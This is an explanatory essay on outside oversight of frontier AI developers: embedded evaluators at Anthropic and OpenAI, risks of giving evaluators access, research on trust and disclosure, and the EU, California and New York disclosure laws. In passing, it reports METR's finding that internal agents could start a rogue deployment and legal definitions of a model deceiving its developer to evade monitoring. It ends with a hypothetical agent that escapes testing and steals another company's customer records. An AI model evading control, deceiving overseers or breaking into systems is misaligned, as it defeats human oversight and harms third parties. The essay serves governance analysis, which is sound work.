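Deeper access can support claims that no amount of querying could. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed four developers, drawing on raw reasoning traces from their internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.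 This conclusion concerns the companies' security as much as their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at one company, which outsiders cannot observe. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, although the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

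An evaluator with a standing presence at a developer can see whether staff follow the safety framework when they haven't prepared for a visit, and can hear about incidents in casual conversation. This kind of access gives the best evidence about everyday practice. But it also makes the public more dependent on the evaluator, because readers of its report cannot repeat months of observation and conversation.

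### What it costs to let people in

Each increase in access gives an attacker more to steal. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts to map the security risks of outside evaluation. They name seven:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
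- stolen login details
- access that stays open after the work has ended

Even simple queries carry some risk, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model. A developer can also expose a model by accident. Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Google supported the RUSI project, and developers have an interest in emphasizing the dangers of access. Even so, Hurel and colleagues reject blanket restrictions. They recommend matching protections to each evaluation, for example by giving evaluators only the access they need and for a limited time.

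The paper covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and explicitly excludes regulators and law enforcement. Most of the risks also apply to regulators, since a thief can use a civil servant's stolen password as easily as a researcher's. A regulator may even be a better target, because it can hold sensitive material from every developer at once. But some of the remedies don't suit regulators. A private evaluator can delete its files when a project ends, but a regulator may need them months later to prove that a company broke a rule. A developer can also refuse to deal with a private evaluator whose security it distrusts, but someone other than the developer would have to set the security standard for a regulator with legal powers.

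### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with this access. The company wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An evaluator with deep access could instead examine the evidence and publish its reasoned conclusions.

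According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six-member team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

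OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with a defined task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice.
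- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

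These terms are narrower than Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that its access is "not comparable". Transluce's staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether they can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

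The two companies also differ on publication. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports, a right it had held over the earlier document review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can now require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For METR's November assessment of AI research, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so readers have to check which terms applied to each report.

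At OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. In Apollo's case, this includes evidence behind a conclusion, though OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce accepted a more serious limit. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the public can learn least about these by other means. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

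The OpenAI pilots with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, and OpenAI can decline to renew them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement is meant to continue, but no law requires it to. METR's pilot with four developers earlier in 2026 gave companies even more freedom, since any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have now named their evaluators publicly, so people would probably notice if either company withdrew early. This gives the evaluators some protection as long as people are paying attention.

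### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement to placing resident examiners in the largest banks. Both provide a desk on site and daily contact with staff, but they are less alike in legal authority, funding, independence and the power to compel.

The plainest difference is legal authority. US law gives federal examiners the right to inspect a national bank without its managers' consent, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and although it can publish a damning report, it cannot stop a training run. A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff know the company can remove them if they "don't play nice".

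Financial independence from the inspected companies is a matter of degree. US national banks pay the fees that fund the agency supervising them, but a bank that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its fee. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Donations provide most of its funding, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the developers, which Gyges counts as payment in kind. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market price. Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

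Gyges's harshest criticism concerns METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges traces ten million dollars of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this is unproven. Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to monitor a company of thousands.

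METR's published policies address some of these points. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. Long before the arrangement with Anthropic, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stated that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Amodei nevertheless proposed that evaluators such as METR verify whether companies keep their safety commitments. Gyges's complaint is therefore partly about how Anthropic described METR, and Gyges thinks METR should have corrected that description.

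The best evidence that dependence affects an evaluator's judgement comes from METR. In its report on the four-company pilot, METR wrote that it needs strong working relationships with developers and that this influenced its work. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. It stood by its conclusions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, sees the same weakness in AEF-1, a standard that an association of evaluators wrote to protect their independence. The standard cannot address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back after a harsh report, and its check on employment misses pending job offers. US law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their post, from taking a job at a bank they recently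 examined. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods, but these are set by agreement rather than by law.

Evaluators such as METR cannot compel answers, whereas a US bank examiner can question a bank's officers under oath. Anthropic has told its staff to be forthcoming with METR, which may work well until a question becomes awkward. An evaluator's access also does not extend to the authorities. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment of its AI research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

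Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

Bank examiners also have an agreed set of things to measure, which no contract or statute could yet give an AI evaluator. For example, they can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to prove false. Until that changes, an evaluator with full access to a company's offices and systems can report what it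 saw and how worried it is, but it cannot certify that the company passed.

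## How openness about development supports trust

People outside an AI company have to decide how far to rely on its systems even though no evaluator can yet certify them. A hospital choosing a model, or a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, depends heavily on what the developer chooses to reveal. Developers often suggest that openness about how they build their systems should earn them trust, but whether it should depends on what they reveal and who can check it.

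### Trust and trustworthiness

In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude towards a person or organisation, while trustworthiness consists of qualities that person or organisation has, such as honesty, competence and reliability. Either can exist without the other. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who defrauded them of billions, and some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. More trust is therefore a poor goal. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" the proper aim.

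Other people decide whether to give a company this kind of trust, so the company can only behave well and provide evidence that it does. O'Neill also thinks people usually need to judge a particular claim or commitment, not a whole institution. For example, a mathematician who has checked the proof may reasonably trust Anthropic's report of an attack on a cipher and still doubt the company's estimate of the risk from its models.

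Polls record whom people trust, which does not help much in judging who deserves trust. That is harder to find out, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill pointed out that polls had generally shown trust falling over the same decades in which institutions had to account for themselves more and more. This does not prove that accountability caused the fall, and she accepted that some of the distrust was deserved, but she also blamed reports and forms that the public could not understand.

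### How people respond to disclosure

Experiments suggest that people give a developer credit for disclosure whether or not they can check it. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade short descriptions of imaginary AI companies. The analysis used each person's last 27 grades, 16,200 in all. The descriptions varied in five respects, including how much the company explained about its technology and how wide a range of conditions it could handle.

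Companies that gave full explanations scored 1.82 points higher than companies that gave none, and those that gave selective explanations scored 0.87 points higher. A system that could cope with many complex environments scored only 0.14 points higher than one limited to standard conditions, about a thirteenth of the gain from full explanation. Yet the participants never saw any explanations, and there was no evidence that they would have understood them. Prissé and colleagues concluded that the act of explaining the technology publicly seems to give people confidence. They recruited through Telegram groups and probably reached too many students, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

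Xu and Dong (2026), in *The responsibility to inform*, gave 270 Americans one of two blog posts from an invented company called BrightPathAI. One post described the company's data sources, known limitations, ethics board and appeals process, and the other made general promotional claims. Participants rated the detailed post 5.86 out of 7 for transparency and the vague one 4.54, which is still above the midpoint. The detailed post also made people more willing to use the company's product, by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, even though they could not check whether the ethics board existed.

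Labels can have a similar effect. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised trust in a system and lowered trust in systems without one. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except to people who trusted the institution that issued them. Those people were at least responding to who issued the seal, which is closer to what O'Neill recommends.

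Disclosure can also reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) tested notices about the use of AI in news articles on 40 readers. Detailed notices lowered their trust, but also made them check sources more often. The notices were about the use of AI, not its development, but the results show why a fall in trust need not be a failure, since readers who check more sources can better judge what to believe.

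### Product and process

A developer can be open about its product by revealing what the finished system does, such as its test scores or how often it refuses dangerous requests. It can also be open about its process by revealing how it built the system and made its decisions, including what the training rewarded, who could have stopped the release, which problems staff found and who overruled those staff. A developer can publish dozens of test scores without revealing whether a bad score would have delayed the release.

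The case for process openness runs as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot test everything a system might do.
2. A sound development process makes failures that nobody tested for less likely.
3. Outsiders can check what a developer claims about its process.
4. So openness about the process can justify relying on the system.

Outsiders cannot test everything. Even a thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of three in every thousand uses, and the results are less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. People can check some narrow claims, though, such as Anthropic's HAWK attack, without knowing how the company trained the model that found it.

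The link between a sound process and fewer hidden failures is well established in some industries. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) observes that airline passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than on manufacturers' publicity about safety, although crashes still happen. But aviation has a long record of accidents that helps show which practices prevent them. Frontier developers have some evidence of this kind for familiar problems. For example, they strengthened filters after government testers broke through them.

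The evidence is much weaker on the danger that humans lose control of AI systems. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. A developer could follow its process faithfully and still not prevent loss of control, the failure that matters most.

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its process more easily when the claims are specific. A promise to hold a review before staff use a new model leaves a record of dates, minutes and names, while a promise to take safety seriously leaves no particular record. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outside reviewers examine whether a company follows its own safety framework, partly because companies that expect a review are more likely to comply. Such a reviewer could confirm that a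 committee met, but would find it harder to establish that the committee could have said no unless it had sometimes done so.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that careful development takes time and money, so companies racing each other may be tempted to overstate their commitment to it. Limits on outsiders' access make this easier, and companies commonly defend them by citing trade secrets, privacy and security.

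Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would need a qualification. Openness lets outsiders judge a developer's process, which may give them a reason to rely on the system or, if the process is careless, a reason not to. They also need evidence that the developer followed that process for the version they are using.

### Verifiable claims

Much of this thinking goes back to Brundage and colleagues, 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. By 2020 many AI developers had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following them. The group wanted developers to make "verifiable claims". They defined these as falsifiable statements for which people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely they are to be true, which is a looser standard than mathematical proof. Those assessing a claim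 might be users asking about privacy, regulators tracing the cause of a car crash, or developers wondering whether their competitors are cutting corners.

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, grouped into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional ones were third-party auditing, "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its flaws), bounties for people who report bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents. These have made the most progress. Red teaming is now routine, some companies pay bounties, and California and the EU call for reports of serious incidents. Auditing has advanced less because evaluators such as METR depend on developers' consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still had to argue for a system of audits that could show whether companies comply with the law.

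The group's software recommendations were audit trails, interpretability research and privacy-preserving machine learning. An audit trail is a record of what a system did and how its makers developed it. Driverless cars already produce something similar, such as the video of the Cruise crash. Frontier developers also keep training logs, but outsiders need permission to see them. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, is far from complete. Privacy-preserving methods already exist and can support a promise about users' data, but they can't support a claim that a model is safe.

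The hardware recommendations were for secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power behind a project, and more computing power for academics. Chips with secure areas, which protect data even from the machine's operator, are on the market, but companies mostly use them to protect data and models, and seldom to prove anything about how they trained a system. Developers can measure their own computing power, but few publish the figures. The US government began a pilot programme in 2024 that gives academics computing time, though far less than a frontier developer uses.

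Brundage and colleagues did not think verification would be enough. They acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values, on whether it involves the people its systems affect, and on what those people can do if something goes wrong.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers disclose about their main general-purpose models. It scores each developer out of 100, using 100 indicators that cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score in this latest edition was 41.

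| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, those two companies shared nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks.

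The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell, but the three figures are not directly comparable. In 2024 the researchers let companies submit information that had not been public before, which explains much of the rise. For 2025 they scored some companies for the first time. They also added new indicators and made several others stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. Part of the fall therefore comes from a harder test. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but none of these in 2025.

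Effort also affects the scores. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from what they could find. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher.

The results show that developers are more open about their products than about how they build them. They tend to publish test results but reveal little about training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This makes the test results less reliable as evidence, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. The index measures only how much companies disclose, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than anyone else's.

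### Documents that reassure without informing

A polished account of a company's safety process may persuade readers without helping them tell a careful developer from a careless one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a market in which people cannot reliably distinguish trustworthy systems from those that "merely perform responsibility".

A document or an outside check is evidence that a developer is careful only if careless developers are less likely to produce or pass it. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and both kinds are equally likely to publish an impressive safety policy. A reader who sees such a policy should still put the chance that its publisher is careful at 50%. Now suppose that an outside check passes 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. Out of 100 developers, 45 careful and 10 careless ones pass, so a developer that passes has about an 82%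 chance of being careful.

The public version of Anthropic's 2026 risk report gave readers too favourable a picture. Only the internal version contained the examples that led METR's reviewers to doubt the company's monitoring. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but people who read only the public version could not have corrected the impression it gave. The public learned of the problem because Anthropic had let METR read the rest and publish its opinion.

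Longer disclosures do not necessarily build more trust. O'Neill describes medical consent forms so complex that patients sign them without understanding what they are agreeing to. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but patients might trust the doctor more after a short, honest explanation. A system card of several hundred pages can be just as hard for ordinary readers to understand, but it is still useful if independent experts read it and explain what matters.

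### Public evidence or confidential review

Cotra argued in September 2026 that the evidence itself should be public, because the industry needs it to develop safety standards. Companies can improve their own practices, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some training to work on safety. But Cotra thinks that lastingly reducing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. To write those standards, people first need to know how large the risk is now, what companies do about it and how well that works, and companies' current claims are too vague to establish this.

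Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and spend less effort verifying what companies already say. They would form hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn one another's methods in enough detail to try them. They now do this mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly one.

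METR, Cotra's employer, does this kind of investigation and would gain influence if the proposal were widely adopted. The proposal would also expose METR's mistakes. When METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, it published an account of its methods, but not its prompts or code.

One reason to keep reviews confidential is that publishing them can do damage. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents audits as a compromise between secrecy, which protects security but prevents oversight, and full disclosure, which may expose a company's technology. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that a restricted audience can learn in detail how well a company complies, with less risk than full publication. Another reason is that most people lack the expertise to interpret a training log. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that private auditors can pay higher salaries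 than government agencies and expand more easily. It also cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to self-assessment and even to direct government testing. This polling is evidence of what people want, but O'Neill's warning about polls applies to it.

Confidential review works reasonably well for a narrow question, such as whether a company held the safety review it had promised. A competent and independent reviewer can publish the answer and keep the minutes private. Confidential review works badly for developing standards, because if a reviewer reports only that a company's monitoring is adequate, other developers cannot copy the method and outside scientists cannot find flaws in it. Cotra's argument is stronger on this point. Developers can often publish the evidence that standards need, such as how often monitoring fails in tests, without showing people how to evade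 it.

Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. A harder problem is who decides on them, since the company under review may do so, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its AI research. O'Neill warned in 2009 against providing "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". METR's readers got more than PR, since they had its conclusions and knew that evidence was missing, but they could not check for themselves whether that evidence supported the conclusions.

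## What the law requires developers to disclose

A law can take some decisions about disclosure away from developers, and legislators have four main tools for doing so:

- A duty to publish makes the developer inform everyone, including attackers and rivals, so legislators usually confine it to general information.
- A duty to report to an agency gives officials confidential information without their having to ask, but only on subjects the legislators thought of.
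- A power to demand information lets officials ask about anything relevant, as NHTSA did when it requested the Cruise video, provided they know enough to ask.
- A power to examine the system lets officials test a model themselves, so they depend less on the developer's answers.

| | US order of 2023 (revoked) | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
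| Publish | Nothing | Summary of training data | Safety framework, report on each new model | Same as California |
| Report to an agency | Training plans, security, test results | Large models, model reports, serious incidents | Risks from internal use, critical incidents | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership |
| Answer demands | No specific power in the order | Article 91 | No new power | No specific power, but officials can add reporting rules |
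| Allow examination | No | Article 92 | No | No |

### The US reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president, among other things, require companies to supply information relevant to national defence. A company that was developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or intended to, had to keep the federal government informed about:

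- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

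Schuett and colleagues noted that the duty applied to systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. It could therefore give officials early warning of the next generation of models, but little information about products already in use. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without Congress because the duty rested on a presidential order. A later order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on voluntary access.

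### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model while the developer is still training it.

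Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training and computing power, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Developers must also give businesses that build on the model the information those businesses need. They must publish a summary of the training data, which is the only one of these disclosures the public is entitled to see.

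For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
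- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

These articles leave many details open, such as what a risk assessment has to contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills them in. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, so it has to show the Commission some other way that it complies.

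The code's main disclosure document is the model report, which the developer must send to the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. Under Measure 7.1 of the code, it also contains the description of the model's use that Charnock and colleagues found too unspecific about internal deployment. The public gets at most a summary of the report. If the AI Office agrees that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report first.

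If the Commission needs more than these reports contain, Article 91 allows it to demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must then provide access through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. None of the other three laws gives regulators the power to examine a model without the developer's consent. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

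The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that answers a formal demand with incomplete or misleading information, which would cover a written account like the one Cruise gave NHTSA.

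### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates.

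A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. A company that breaks its framework can now be penalized. But the company writes the framework itself, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

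Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, including basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

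A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for others to use, so using a model internally, as Anthropic did early on with Mythos Preview, does not trigger a report.

California is supposed to learn about large developers' internal use of their models from confidential summaries of catastrophic risk. Developers send these to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The office has no new power to obtain the full assessment behind a summary, so officials may be unable to tell if a company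 has underestimated a risk.

Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
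- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such deception do not count)

If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Public-records law does not cover the incident reports or the summaries on internal use. From 2027, the office will give the governor and legislature an anonymised yearly report on the incidents.

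The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

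Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the original bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. As of December 2026, developers do not yet owe New York any reports under the act.

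The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies much of California's law, including its computing and revenue thresholds, its requirements to publish a framework and a transparency report, and its definition of a critical safety incident. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

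New York is stricter about timing. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so putting off a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline. A large developer needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and the people officials should contact, and renew it at least every two years. They pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. The supervising office, part of the Department of Financial Services, will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and $3 million for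 each later one.

The office's rulemaking power could matter more than any of these differences. The office may consider requiring further reports or publications, such as information after an incident or copies of safety frameworks. SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable general power, so closing a gap in the law's reporting duties may require a new law.

Congress could override both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must still comply unless Congress or a court intervenes. Both states also let a developer meet its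 duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Most of these duties rely on companies to describe themselves accurately, and an employee may be the only person who knows that a description is wrong. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report but doesn't have to be right. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem, but not reports to journalists.

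SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden incident must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors and officers of the reports every quarter.

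In court, an employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. This helps employees because the company usually holds the records of why it dismissed someone.

New York's final law has no whistleblower protection of its own and does not require third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. Employees there must rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. That directive covers contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances protects people who go public.

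### An incident during internal testing

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer that has signed the EU code and operates in New York is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes the test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies customer records. The developer's reporting duties depend on what else happened.

| What happened | EU AI Office | California | New York |
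|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke in, and nobody was hurt | Within 5 days under the code | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| It also deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Within 5 days | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| The break-in disrupted a hospital and injured a patient | Within 5 days, or 2 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
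| A patient was injured and others are in imminent danger | As above | Suitable authority within 24 hours | Suitable authority within 24 hours |

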